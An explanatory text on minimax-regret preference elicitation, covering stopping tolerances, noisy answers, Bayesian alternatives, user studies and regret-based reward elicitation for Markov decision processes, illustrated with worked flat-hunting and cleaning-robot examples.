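Suppose the tolerance for the flats is 1.6. "A or C?" always ends the interview after one question, as it did with the earlier tolerance of 1.8. The current-solution strategy starts with "B or A?" instead, and if the answer is B, the system must also ask "B or C?"

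The shorter interview can give the person a worse flat, even though both interviews keep the loss within the tolerance. The person with a real weight of 0.45 would get flat A and lose 1.4 points, whereas the two-question interview would end with B.

### A small gain can hide a large regret

If the threshold of 1.6 applies to the gain from a question instead of to regret, the system stops before asking anything, because the best first question guarantees a cut in regret of only 1.5. It recommends B with a regret of 3.

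Wang and Boutilier adopt the small-gain rule for simplicity when they describe their scores. The rule can stop an interview too early, because the next question may offer little gain either when the recommendation is already good or when regret will fall only after two or three answers together. In the auctions where maximin improvement stalled, the interviews ended with an average minimax regret of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

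Expected improvement can fail in the same way if the threshold is above zero. For the three restaurants, the best first question has an expected gain of 0.25. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would stop before asking it, with regret at 1, the highest possible value. A low score is therefore a better reason to switch to another method of choosing questions than to end the interview.

### What is another question worth?

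Boutilier and colleagues mention the cost rule as an alternative to a fixed tolerance. The cost rule is hard to apply because a question's effect on regret differs from its expected benefit to the person.

If every weight in the flats example is equally likely, the expected loss is the average amount by which the recommended flat falls short of the best one.

| Stage | Worst-case regret | Expected loss |
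|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 3 | 0.81 |
| After "A or C?" | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| After "B or A?" | 2 | 0.25 |

Asking "A or C?" halves the worst-case regret and gains the average person 0.53 points. Asking "B or A?" guarantees a smaller cut in regret but gains the average person slightly more, 0.56 points. That gain comes entirely from people who answer A and so get a better flat. People who answer B get the same flat they would have got without the question, but with a stronger guarantee.

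If answering a question takes 0.6 points of effort, neither question is worth asking on its own. Asking "B or A?" and then, if necessary, "B or C?" isn't worth it either. That plan removes the whole expected loss of 0.81, but it takes 1.625 questions on average, or 0.975 points of effort. A system that compared only the drop in regret, from 3 to 1.5, with the effort of 0.6 would still ask.

Part of the cost rule needs no probabilities, however. The person's true regret can't exceed the maximum regret of the recommended option, so all the remaining questions together can't improve their result by more than that amount. If a single question costs more than the current minimax regret, the system should stop, whatever the person's utility function is. If the questions serve only to improve this choice, there is therefore no reason to set τ below the cost of one question. When minimax regret is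 higher than that cost, another question may still not be worth asking, because the worst case may be unlikely.

To go further, the system needs a probability distribution over utility functions. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) keeps the structure of minimax regret but replaces each pairwise regret with its expected value. The system recommends the option whose largest expected regret against any single alternative is smallest. Expected regret is easier to compare with the burden of asking another question, but its accuracy depends on the distribution.

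### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance is easiest to choose when utility is money. *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions* (Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields, 2004) studies procurement auctions, in which suppliers bid to sell items to one buyer. The utility of a set of winning bids is the value of its non-price features, such as a small number of suppliers, minus its cost. In the paper's simulations, the best sets were worth 23,960 on average, so a tolerance of 240 would be about 1% of that. A buyer can compare 240 with the cost of the staff time needed to answer more questions.

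Without a money scale, a designer can express regret as a share of the best achievable utility, as Boutilier and colleagues did for rental cars and houses, but that share depends on where the utility scale puts zero. In the worst case, flat B gives the person 7 points when flat A would give 10, a loss of 30%. If every flat came with the same furniture, worth 90 points, the person would get 97 points instead of 100, still a loss of 3 points but only 3%.

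The designer can also use a scale on which the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Wang and Boutilier use this scale, so a regret of 0.1 is a tenth of the difference between the extremes. For the flats, the extremes might score 0 and 10 on both features, so a tolerance of 1.6 points would be 0.16. If the designer chose a best outcome that scored 100 on both, the same loss would be 0.016. A tolerance copied from one application to another can therefore permit a much larger loss than the designer intended.

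The tolerance is easier to judge when it is expressed as a trade-off. For someone who weighs quiet and closeness equally, 1.6 points is the loss from a flat that scores 3.2 points lower on quiet and the same on closeness. A person who would barely notice that difference can accept the tolerance.

### Testing the rule without recomputing regret every time

A system that cuts the regret calculation short must compare τ with the upper bound. It can also run the stopping test less often. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* notes that the halving strategy needs minimax regret only to decide when to stop, so the system can compute it only after every k questions.

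Boutilier and colleagues suggest the same for the optimistic-pessimistic strategy. They also suggest a test that takes less computation. After each answer, the system computes the maximum regret of only the option with the highest upper bound on its utility. If that regret is below τ, the system can safely recommend the option.

Testing only after every k questions can't make the system stop too early, but it can add up to k − 1 unnecessary questions. If the person leaves between two tests, the guarantee for the option from the last test still holds, because the answers since then can't have raised its maximum regret.

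### Being right and proving it

A system often recommends a good option long before it can prove that the option is good. In Wang and Boutilier's auctions, minimax regret took about four times as many questions as true regret to fall below 0.1. In one of the simulated procurement auctions, the first recommendation was already the best, and the rest of the interaction only proved it.

The gap arises because the guarantee has to cover the least favourable utility function in U, and few people have it. Among the flat-hunters, everyone with a weight between 1/4 and 5/8 starts with the right recommendation but a maximum regret of 3. The system can't stop early for these people because it doesn't know who they are. The published gaps also come from simulated users, whose utilities the researchers drew at random from distributions they chose. A population with more extreme tastes would have a smaller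 gap.

One argument against the extra questions is that people lose patience. In the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, the 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions. Those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. A shorter interview with a weaker guarantee might have recorded some of their preferences. The later questions also help the person less if the recommendation is usually right by then.

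The opposing argument is that an average doesn't help the person who falls into the bad case. Boutilier and colleagues report that this had become a source of contention with procurement clients, who did not want to "leave money on the table" even when the odds of doing so were low. They wanted a limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions, and an expected value doesn't provide one.

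The guarantee has a second use in procurement. The buyer is usually an organization whose members disagree. The finance chief wants low cost, marketing staff want reliable delivery and plant managers want few suppliers. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields found that buyers would often give loose ranges for the weights on these features but would not commit to exact numbers. From these ranges, the system can calculate the most the organization could gain by settling the remaining disagreement. Once that amount is small, the departments can stop negotiating.

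Their tests also show why a buyer might prefer a tolerance to the zero-regret rule. Simulated buyers narrowed the ranges step by step in 100 auctions, each with 50 items and 500 bids. Regret fell very quickly at first and reached zero early in many of the auctions. In one, regret was very low long before step 100 but had still not reached zero by then, so removing the last of the regret can take most of the steps.

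The extra questions therefore make more sense when the stakes are high or the person must justify the choice to others. Someone renting a car may reasonably stop once the recommendation looks good. Braziunas and Boutilier's system allows for both cases. It can stop when regret is acceptable or when elicitation becomes too burdensome, or it can show the current regret and let the person decide whether to continue.

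### Letting the person stop at any time

Recent work on database search gives the person this control, though without the running guarantee. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, consider databases in which each house or car has up to hundreds of attributes. They assume that a person cares about at most five of them. Their system first uses comparisons to find out which attributes matter, then learns how much each one matters. The person can stop at any point:

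- If they stop while the system is still looking for the important attributes, it shows them a set of options, 30 by default.
- If they stop later, it recommends one option that is best under some utility function consistent with their answers.
- If they continue to the end, it certifies their favourite.

In simulations with 100 attributes and 100,000 options, the full interview took between 29 and 42 questions, depending on how many attributes mattered, while an older method took about 1,100. Much of the difference comes from the stopping rule. The older method stopped only after 10,000 questions or once the widths of the ranges for all 100 weights added up to less than a billionth, which is far more precision than a person choosing a house needs.

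Liao and colleagues measure loss by the regret ratio, the shortfall from the best option as a share of that option's utility. After 15 questions, the best of the 30 options shown fell short by less than 4.5% on average at every database size they tested. With no questions, the best option in a set of 60 fell short by 9.0%, compared with 10.7% for a random set. These figures are true regret, which they could measure because they had created the simulated users. A real person who stops after 15 questions gets no upper bound on their own loss and still has to look through 30 options.

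The researchers also asked 30 people to try the system on a database of cars with 57 attributes. The rival system made people start by picking the attributes they cared about, and then generally asked fewer questions. Participants rated the new system's way of asking questions 7.10 on average, and the rival's 6.37. Eighteen preferred the new system's recommendation, eight preferred the rival's and four found them comparable. The burden of an interview evidently depends on how hard the questions are as well as how many there are, so a rule that treats every question as equally burdensome may stop at the wrong time.

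### When the list of options changes

Flat D showed that a regret guarantee may no longer hold when the list of options changes. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that an accurate estimate of the person's weights does carry over to a new list.

Suppose the flat-hunter answered B to both "B or A?" and "B or C?". Their weight on quiet then lies between 1/4 and 5/8, and flat B has a regret of zero, so the system stops. A week later a fourth flat, E, comes onto the market with 14 for quiet and 2 for closeness, so its utility is 2 + 12w.

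| Flat | Utility at w = 1/4 | Utility at w = 5/8 | Maximum regret before E | Maximum regret after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| E | 5 | 9.5 | not available | 2 |

The system now recommends E, with a regret of 2, above the tolerance of 1.6. A tenant who has already signed for B could be 2.5 points worse off than in E, although B was provably the best flat a week earlier. Removing A or C would do less damage, because B's maximum regret can't rise when the adversary has fewer rivals to choose from.

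Suppose the system had asked two more halving questions before it stopped. The range for w would have shrunk from 0.375 to about 0.094, so its midpoint would be within 0.05 of the true weight. A flat's utility changes with w at a rate equal to its quiet score minus its closeness score. If the system recommends the flat that is best at the midpoint, the person's loss is at most 0.05 times the difference between that flat's rate and the rate of the flat that is best at the true weight. If all scores lie between 0 and 15, the two rates differ by at most 30, so the loss is at most 1.5. That is within the tolerance for any list of such flats, including lists not yet seen.

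Two questions are enough here because the flats have only one unknown weight. The transplant system has six goals, and the same kind of accuracy took about 40 questions. Zilberstein and colleagues also needed accurate weights because they wanted to combine the stakeholders' preferences. If each person's estimated weights are within ε of their true weights, the average of the estimates is within ε of the true average. Regret certificates for individual choices can't be averaged in this way.

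Regret can provide the same accuracy if the system calculates it over every conceivable mix of outcomes, but regret must then fall much lower. To learn the weights to within 0.05, the system must reduce regret to 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. When Zilberstein and colleagues adapted minimax regret to this purpose in simulations, it needed more questions than their own method. The simulations tested learning the weights, which minimax regret elicitation is normally meant to avoid.

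The earlier answers remain useful when the options change. The person's weight still lies between 1/4 and 5/8, so the system can recompute regret with E on the list and detect that its guarantee no longer holds. Then asking "B or E?" brings regret back to zero, whichever flat the person picks. This only works if the person is still available. A flat-hunter can answer another question on the day a new flat appears, but a transplant system would have to consult its stakeholders again each time the achievable outcomes changed.

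## What happens when people answer wrongly, and would a probabilistic method do better?

A regret guarantee holds only while the person's actual utility function is in U. One wrong answer can remove that function from U, and later answers can't restore it because answers only remove functions.

Suppose a flat-hunter's true weight on quiet is 0.9, so they would score flat A at 9.2, B at 7 and C at 1.8. The system asks "B or A?", and the person misreads the question and says B, so the system keeps only weights up to 5/8. It then asks "B or C?", and the person correctly says B. The weight now appears to lie between 1/4 and 5/8, and B is the best flat throughout that range. The system reports zero regret and stops, but B is 2.2 points worse than A for this person. A correct first answer would have ended the interview with flat A.

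More questions about w would not help. The person would truthfully keep choosing the higher range, and the interval would shrink toward 5/8, the remaining weight nearest the true one. The current-solution strategy can't reveal the mistake either, since it never asks a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones. Adam and Destercke's *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* gives a similar example about sandwiches, titled "A single error to ruin everything".

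The damage depends on the kind of mistake. Someone with a weight of 0.65 who wrongly chooses B over A loses only 0.2 points, because the two flats are nearly equal for them. Misreading a question can do much more damage than hesitating between two close options.

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measures how often wrong answers keep a method from finding the best option. Its simulated users chose among 1,000 options and answered 10% of comparisons wrongly. The current-solution strategy found the best option in 60% of runs with three criteria but only 28% with six. Longer interviews leave more room for error. A person who errs one time in ten has a 59% chance of answering all of five questions correctly, but only a 17% chance of answering all of seventeen correctly. The success rates of 60% and 28% count a near-best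 recommendation as a failure, so they do not show how much the users lost.

### Allowing for errors without probabilities

The simplest remedy is to accept "I don't know", as Boutilier and colleagues suggested, and treat the two options as about equal. If the person gives that answer to "B or A?" and the system takes it to mean that the options differ by at most 1 point, then w lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and minimax regret falls to 1. The guarantee still holds if the person's idea of "about equal" matches the system's. Accepting "I don't know" reduces forced guesses, but it doesn't help when someone confidently gives the wrong answer.

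Allowing a margin of error in each answer protects against some of those mistakes. With a margin of 1 point, the answer "B" to "B or A?" means only that A is at most 1 point better than B. After the answers "B" and "B", the weight can be anywhere from 1/8 to 3/4, and B has a maximum regret of 1 instead of zero. The guarantee holds if no answer is off by more than the margin. The flat-hunter with a weight of 0.9 was off by 2.2 points, so a margin of 1 would not protect them. A margin of 2.2 would, but the two answers would then reduce regret only from 3 to 2.2.

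Vayanos and colleagues use a more general version, in which the errors must satisfy linear constraints, such as a cap on their total size. They consider an earlier method, which limits the number of inconsistent answers, too conservative because it allows unlikely errors. In the flats example, allowing one wrong answer out of two would make every weight possible again and return regret to 3.

Adam and Destercke attach a degree of confidence to each answer, which either the person or the analyst can supply. They use possibility theory, which gives each weight a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence 0.7 leaves the weights that agree with it at 1 and lowers the others to 0.3. One way to combine answers is to give each weight the lowest degree that any answer assigns to it. Maximum regret then becomes an average over levels of possibility:

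EMR(x) = Σᵢ (αᵢ − αᵢ₊₁) · MRᵢ(x)

Here α₁ = 1, and the later α values are the lower degrees in descending order, ending with 0. MRᵢ(x) is the maximum regret of x over the weights whose possibility is at least αᵢ. If the flat-hunter gives both answers with confidence 0.7, weights between 1/4 and 5/8 have possibility 1 and the rest have 0.3. The extended regret of B is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

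Since the number is above zero, the system can continue. Under the adapted current-solution strategy, it asks "B or A?" again, because A is still the alternative that gives B the most regret. Suppose the person now says A with confidence 0.9. Weights above 5/8 keep a possibility of 0.3, and all lower weights fall to 0.1. The extended regret is now 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so the system switches to A, the correct flat.

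Apart from the exact tie at 5/8, no weight now has a possibility above 0.3. Adam and Destercke measure inconsistency by the shortfall from 1, here 0.7. A large shortfall suggests that the person made a mistake or that the model is wrong. For example, a weighted sum is the wrong model for someone who prefers balanced options. Extended regret still never rises, but it is an upper bound on the real loss only while there are no errors. Before the repeated question, it was 0.9, although the person stood to lose 2.2.

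Repeating questions is another remedy. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time. Repetition corrects slips of attention, but not errors that come from misunderstanding the question in the same way every time.

Escamocher and colleagues repeat questions only where the repetition could matter. Their method draws thousands of possible weight vectors at random and counts how many of the person's answers each one contradicts. It keeps every vector within two contradictions of the lowest count and stops when all of these have the same best option. For the flats, the interview would run as follows:

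1. The person wrongly prefers B to A, then correctly prefers B to C. Weights between 1/4 and 5/8 contradict no answer, and all other weights contradict one, so they stay in the running.
2. The method asks "B or A?" again, and the person says A. Weights that favour A and weights that favour B now contradict one answer each.
3. The person says A three more times. Weights that favour B now contradict four answers, three more than weights that favour A, so the method recommends A.

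The recovery takes six questions instead of two. The method needs neither a prior nor an error rate. Escamocher and colleagues prove long-run results about finding the best option, but these put no limit on how much a particular person could lose. The cut-off of two contradictions also assumes something about how often people err. In tests with four criteria, the method always found the best option when up to 15% of answers were wrong. The success rate fell to 94% at 20% and 88% at 25%, where a higher cut-off would be needed.

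Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) state in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* that minimax-regret methods cannot handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. That is fair for the original methods, but extensions that use margins or confidence degrees allow for some errors. Their own system fits a utility function that ranks the compared options as the person did, with some violations allowed. An early mistake can therefore lose its influence as other answers accumulate, but the system has no set U from which to compute a worst-case loss.

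### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions. It also needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for each utility function. After an answer, the method applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each function's probability by the probability that a person with that function would give that answer, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The system recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

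Suppose every weight is equally likely at first and people answer 10% of comparisons wrongly. The table follows the flat-hunter with a weight of 0.9, who makes one mistake and then answers correctly.

| Answers so far | Probability that A is best | Probability that B is best | Probability that C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| B over A (wrong) | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| then B over C | 9% | 84% | 6% |
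| then A over B | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| then A over B again | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Answers never rule out the person's true weight, so two correct answers are enough to outweigh the mistake. If the interview stops after the second answer, however, the system recommends B with an expected loss of 0.2 points, but this person actually loses 2.2.

The usual standard for choosing a question is its expected value of information, which is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best recommendation now. For the flats, errors in 10% of answers reduce this value from 0.56 points to 0.35 for "B or A?" and from 0.53 to 0.24 for "A or C?". "A or C?" loses more because a single answer of C is no longer strong enough evidence for the system to stop recommending B.

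Noise can also make a myopic Bayesian system stop too early. After the second answer in the table, one more "A over B" would leave A and B equally likely to be best, but B would still have a slightly higher expected utility. No single answer to any other comparison would change the recommendation either. Each question therefore has an expected value of zero, although two answers together could correct the mistake.

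Viappiani and Boutilier say that calculating the value of information exactly takes too much computation for live use except in simple cases. Their theorem about questions and recommendations helps here too, because in the Bayesian setting the set of options with the highest expected utility, if the person picks their favourite from it, is also a myopically best choice query. This result is robust to two common models of error, one with a constant error rate and one where errors are likelier between close options. A system can build a good set by adding one option at a time, with a proven limit on how far it falls short of the best set.

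Escamocher and colleagues also tested a Bayesian method of this kind. For runs in which 10% of answers were wrong, the table gives the average number of questions, followed by the share of runs that found the best of the 1,000 options.

| Criteria | Current-solution strategy | Counting contradictions | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 (60%) | 10.7 (100%) | 12.1 (97%) |
| 4 | 7.8 (34%) | 22.2 (100%) | 17.9 (99%) |
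| 5 | 11.9 (34%) | 30.4 (97%) | 26.5 (97%) |
| 6 | 16.7 (28%) | 35.9 (100%) | 35.9 (100%) |

Both error-tolerant methods required at least twice as many questions as the current-solution strategy. Counting contradictions took about 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. A version that chose the comparison dividing the remaining vectors most evenly needed only 28.4 questions with six criteria, but took 4.8 seconds per question. The simulated users made random, independent errors, which are the easiest kind for these methods to correct.

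### Averaging regret over the distribution

The expected-regret rule in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, by Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, combines the two approaches, and it keeps the current-solution strategy for choosing questions. For a probability distribution p over utility functions, its formulas are:

PER(x, y) = E over u from p of max{0, u(y) − u(x)}

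MER(x) = max over available y of PER(x, y)

MMER = min over available x of MER(x)

PER is the pairwise expected regret, MER the maximum expected regret and MMER the minimax expected regret. The term max{0, …} counts only the utility functions under which y is better, so cases where x is better can't offset them.

With equally likely weights, flat B has an expected regret of 0.56 against A and 0.25 against C, so its MER is 0.56, compared with 1.56 for A and 2.53 for C. The system would therefore recommend B and ask "B or A?", as the ordinary current-solution strategy does. B's MER is lower than its full expected loss of 0.81 because it includes the loss against only one rival at a time, so MER is not an upper bound on the expected loss.

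The response model adds normally distributed noise to the difference in utility between the two options, so people err more often when the options are close. Because an exact update has no simple formula, the procedure alternates between drawing noisy utility differences that match the answer and revising a normal distribution over the weights. It then draws 100 weight vectors, groups them into 20 clusters and computes the regrets from the cluster centres, using a form of constraint generation.

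The interview can stop when MMER falls below a threshold, such as a percentage of its starting value. In the experiments, it stopped when MMER stabilized or after 15 questions.

Bourdache and colleagues tested the method on 50 random knapsack problems with 100 items and five objectives. At the higher noise level, 24% of answers were wrong, but the final recommendations still averaged at least 96% of the best available value. They averaged at least 98% when 16% or none of the answers were wrong. Choosing each question took about four seconds.

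On the knapsack problems at the higher noise level, a minimax-regret method that assumed correct answers stopped after fewer questions, but its recommendations never exceeded 94% of the best value and reached at most 90% in three-quarters of the problems. From the sixth question on, the hybrid reached at least 95% in three-quarters of the problems. The hybrid did less well when assigning 50 people to five shared resources, with an average score of about 86% in the worst case.

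This comparison used simulated people who each cared about only one of the five objectives, which makes the first recommendation especially poor. Their errors also came from the same noise model that the hybrid uses to interpret answers, so the results do not show how well it handles other kinds of mistakes.

### Which assumptions are easier to defend?

One argument for a probabilistic method is that the worst case is rare. Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, notes that minimax regret sometimes overstates the actual regret by an order of magnitude, which leads to unnecessary questions. Expected regret is more accurate but requires additional assumptions about the person, which Hines considers only sometimes reasonable. A system that questions many people can draw on earlier users' answers, and Hines develops a measure of regret for that situation.

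A single decision-maker offers no such data. Vayanos and colleagues work with sets of possible preferences partly to avoid estimating a distribution, because a housing agency chooses a policy once and the choice affects thousands of people. Treating all weights as equally likely does not solve the problem. If the flat-hunting system scored quiet from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, equally likely weights would raise the probability that A is the best flat from 37.5% to 86%, though neither the flats nor the person would have changed. Regret also depends on the choice of scale, but a designer who uses a prior must justify the probabilities as well.

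Minimax regret bounds each person's loss, but that bound can be false once people make mistakes, so relying on it in practice means assuming that errors are small or rare. A Bayesian method instead requires assuming a prior distribution and an error rate, and it controls only the average loss, even when the prior is right.

Some errors mislead both approaches because they are systematic. A standard gamble assumes that people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, but Hines points to strong evidence that they systematically depart from this. Suppose someone with a weight of 0.55 on quiet treats a 70% chance as if it were 50%. Given a choice between a guaranteed flat worth 5.5 points and a 70% chance of one worth 10, with nothing otherwise, they choose the guaranteed flat. The system concludes that w is above 0.7, calculates zero regret for A and recommends it, although B is 0.6 points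 better for them. They would give the same answer if asked again. Hines shows that the standard procedure can conflict with cumulative prospect theory, and proposes different gamble questions compatible with both that theory and minimax regret.

People may also change their minds during the interview. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct preferences while deciding instead of reporting existing ones, so an early answer can be sincere but out of date. A regret-based system treats that answer as permanent, while a Bayesian system with a fixed utility function treats the conflict as noise and gives the old answer as much weight as the new one.

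### Studies with real people

Simulated users make only the errors a researcher programs, so tests with people are an important check. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, studied 40 users of UTPREF, a system that helps students find rental accommodation. It recommends apartments by minimax regret, using a utility function split into factors.

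Braziunas and Boutilier tested whether the system found optimal or nearly optimal apartments and whether people understood and accepted the minimax regret criterion. They found the criterion effective, understandable and intuitively appealing. Their study is better evidence of practical value than another simulation, because the participants could misjudge, hesitate and misunderstand. But it covers 40 people and one kind of choice, and it does not show that a reported regret bound remains valid after a wrong answer.

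They also compared questions that have a precise meaning in the utility model with simpler, ambiguous questions. The simpler ones worked just as well. A designer may therefore gain little by making a question exact if it also becomes harder to answer.

Liao and colleagues showed 30 participants options from databases of cars, houses and basketball players, which had 57, 33 and 104 attributes respectively, and asked which attributes they considered when comparing the options. In every database, more than 80% of participants named five or fewer. For cars, 12 of the 30 named exactly three. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a comparison of two full descriptions may reveal a preference about only a few attributes. A system that treats the answer as a judgment of all 57 car attributes could then exclude the person's real utility function even if the person made no mistake.

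## How does regret-driven questioning work for the reward function of an agent?

A robot, or a program that manages computers, makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. Designers usually use a reward function to describe what such an agent should do. The function gives a number to each action in each situation, and there can be hundreds of these numbers. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier (2009; online version 2012), applies minimax regret to reward functions.

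### Policies and visitation frequencies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. For each action in each state, transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each state next, and the reward function gives a number for taking that action there. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state, and its value is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

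Suppose a cleaning robot starts at its dock. It can go to the kitchen or to the hall, and it then cleans that room for as long as it runs. Each action always works, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. The designer knows only ranges for three rewards:

- Each step of cleaning the kitchen is worth between 0.3 and 0.5.
- Each step of cleaning the hall is worth between 0 and 1.
- The trip to the hall is worth between −2 and 0, because the robot may disturb someone in the living room.

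The trip to the kitchen is worth 0.

The visitation frequency of a state and action is how often a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip from the dock counts once, and cleaning counts 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. The value of a policy with visitation frequencies f is then a weighted sum:

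value = sum over all states s and actions a of r(s, a) · f(s, a)

The frequencies follow from the transition probabilities, so only the rewards r(s, a) are unknown. A policy's value is linear in those rewards, just as a flat's utility was linear in the weight on quiet. This linearity allows a system to treat policies as options and reuse the earlier definitions of regret. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, relies on it throughout its treatment of uncertain rewards.

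When asked about rewards, unlike when asked about flats, people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value. Someone might call the living room a good place for the robot to be only because it leads to the hall, and the system would then count the benefit of the hall twice.

### Regret between policies

U becomes the set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far, and policies replace options. A policy's maximum regret is therefore the largest amount by which another policy could outperform it under any reward function in the set.

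| Policy | Lowest value | Highest value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 9 − 2.7 = 6.3 |
| Hall | −2 + 9 × 0 = −2 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 − (−2) = 6.5 |

The kitchen policy has the smaller maximum regret, so it is the current solution. Its witness is the hall policy, with a reward function that makes the hall worth 1 per step, the kitchen worth 0.3 per step and the trip harmless.

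Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random. If the robot chose a room by tossing a nearly fair coin at the dock, its maximum regret would be only 3.2, because no reward function makes both rooms the wrong choice. The rest of this example uses only the two fixed policies.

Real problems have too many policies to list. Even 10 states and 5 actions give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, deterministic policies. Regan and Boutilier therefore use constraint generation. Its master problem is a linear program that solves quickly. The search for the worst rival is much slower, because it needs a 0–1 variable for every state and action. Maximin can avoid this search by working backwards one step at a time. Regret doesn't seem to allow this, since the adversary could then give the same state different rewards at different times.

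Minimax regret could be calculated exactly only for small problems. A faster version allows fractional values for variables that the exact version requires to be whole numbers. On random problems, this changed the calculated minimax regret by well under 10% on average. The approximation can underestimate minimax regret but never overestimate it, so the system still needs to calculate the exact maximum regret of its policy before it stops.

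*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret in the same way for a finite list of possible MDPs, which may differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards.

### Weighting each interval by visits

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries about the midpoint of an interval, such as "Is the reward for cleaning the hall at least 0.5?" Their halving strategy picks the widest interval, as before. Their current-solution strategy multiplies each interval's width by the visitation frequency under the current policy or the witness policy, whichever is larger, and asks about the reward with the largest product.

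For the cleaning robot, the scores are 9 × 1 = 9 for cleaning the hall, 1 × 2 = 2 for the trip and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 for cleaning the kitchen. The current-solution strategy therefore selects the question about the hall. The halving strategy selects the question about the trip, which has the widest interval but happens only once.

| First question | Minimax regret after "yes" | Minimax regret after "no" |
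|---|---|---|
| Is the trip to the hall worth at least −1? (halving) | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Is cleaning the hall worth at least 0.5 per step? (current solution) | 2 | 1.8 |

### The 2009 experiments

Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions each, so each had 50 unknown rewards. They drew the true rewards at random, placed random bounds around them and had a simulated user answer truthfully. They compared four procedures, pairing each of two criteria for choosing a policy, minimax regret and maximin, with each of the two question strategies.

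Minimax regret with the current-solution strategy did best. It proved a policy optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 rewards. It found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served only to prove how good that policy was. For comparison, narrowing every reward's interval to a sixteenth of its original width would take 200 yes-or-no questions.

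When the current-solution strategy chose the questions, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end, compared with 15.6% for the halving strategy. Halving nevertheless reduced regret more slowly. Across the 20 problems, the current-solution strategy asked no questions about most of the 1,000 rewards and up to eight about a few.

The second test was a computing problem in which an agent moves three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. It has 90 states and 10 actions, so 900 rewards. The servers answer the questions, and each answer takes a lot of optimization and simulation, so extra questions use up computing time rather than a person's patience.

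Minimax regret and true regret both fell to almost zero after 200 questions. The system asked about only 106.5 different rewards on average, or 12% of them. When it used the same question rule but chose policies by maximin, it asked about just over 68% of the rewards.

The 12% figure probably makes the saving look larger than it is, because the 900 rewards come from a much smaller number of utilities. Each of the two servers can hold from zero to three units at three levels of demand, which gives 24 utilities in total. If the cost of moving resources is known, 96 questions would narrow each utility to a sixteenth of its range. The comparison with maximin still holds, because both procedures worked on the same 900 intervals. The researchers used the approximate regret calculation for this problem, so the reported minimax regret may be slightly too low, but that doesn't affect the figures for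 true regret.

These are early results from small problems with perfectly accurate answers. They show that an agent can find a good policy without knowing most of its reward function, but not how well people answer questions about the reward for a single step.

### Why regret-driven questions won on maximin's own measure

Maximin chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value, but in the random problems it led on that measure only at the very beginning. After that, minimax regret with the current-solution strategy produced policies with higher guaranteed values, even though it isn't designed to maximize them. Its policies also had much lower true regret.

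The reason is that maximin provides no witness, so the current-solution strategy chooses questions only about the rewards that the maximin policy collects. With minimax regret, it also considers the rewards of the witness, the rival policy that might be much better.

Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot really values a step in the kitchen at 0.42 and a step in the hall at 0.8. Under both maximin and minimax regret, the first question is about the kitchen. After that, maximin leads only to questions about the kitchen, first whether a step there is worth at least 0.4 and then whether it is worth at least 0.45. Minimax regret leads to questions about the hall, first whether a step there is worth at least 0.5 and then whether it is worth at least 0.75.

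| Questions answered | Guaranteed value, maximin | Guaranteed value, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 (kitchen) | 2.7 (kitchen) |
| 1 | 3.6 (kitchen) | 2.5 (hall) |
| 2 | 3.6 (kitchen) | 4.75 (hall) |

The hall is now certain to be worth more than the kitchen could be, so minimax regret is zero and the interview can stop. Maximin asks only about its cautious choice, the kitchen, so its questions never reveal that the hall is safe. However many it asks, it can never guarantee more than 9 × 0.42 = 3.78.

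### Learning a robot's behaviour instead of its weights

Asking about one reward at a time is precise but unnatural, so Regan and Boutilier suggested comparing whole sequences of behaviour instead. Robotics researchers adopted this kind of comparison. A robot shows a person two possible paths, and the person picks one. The system must learn the weights in each path's cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the path's length and how close it passes to people.

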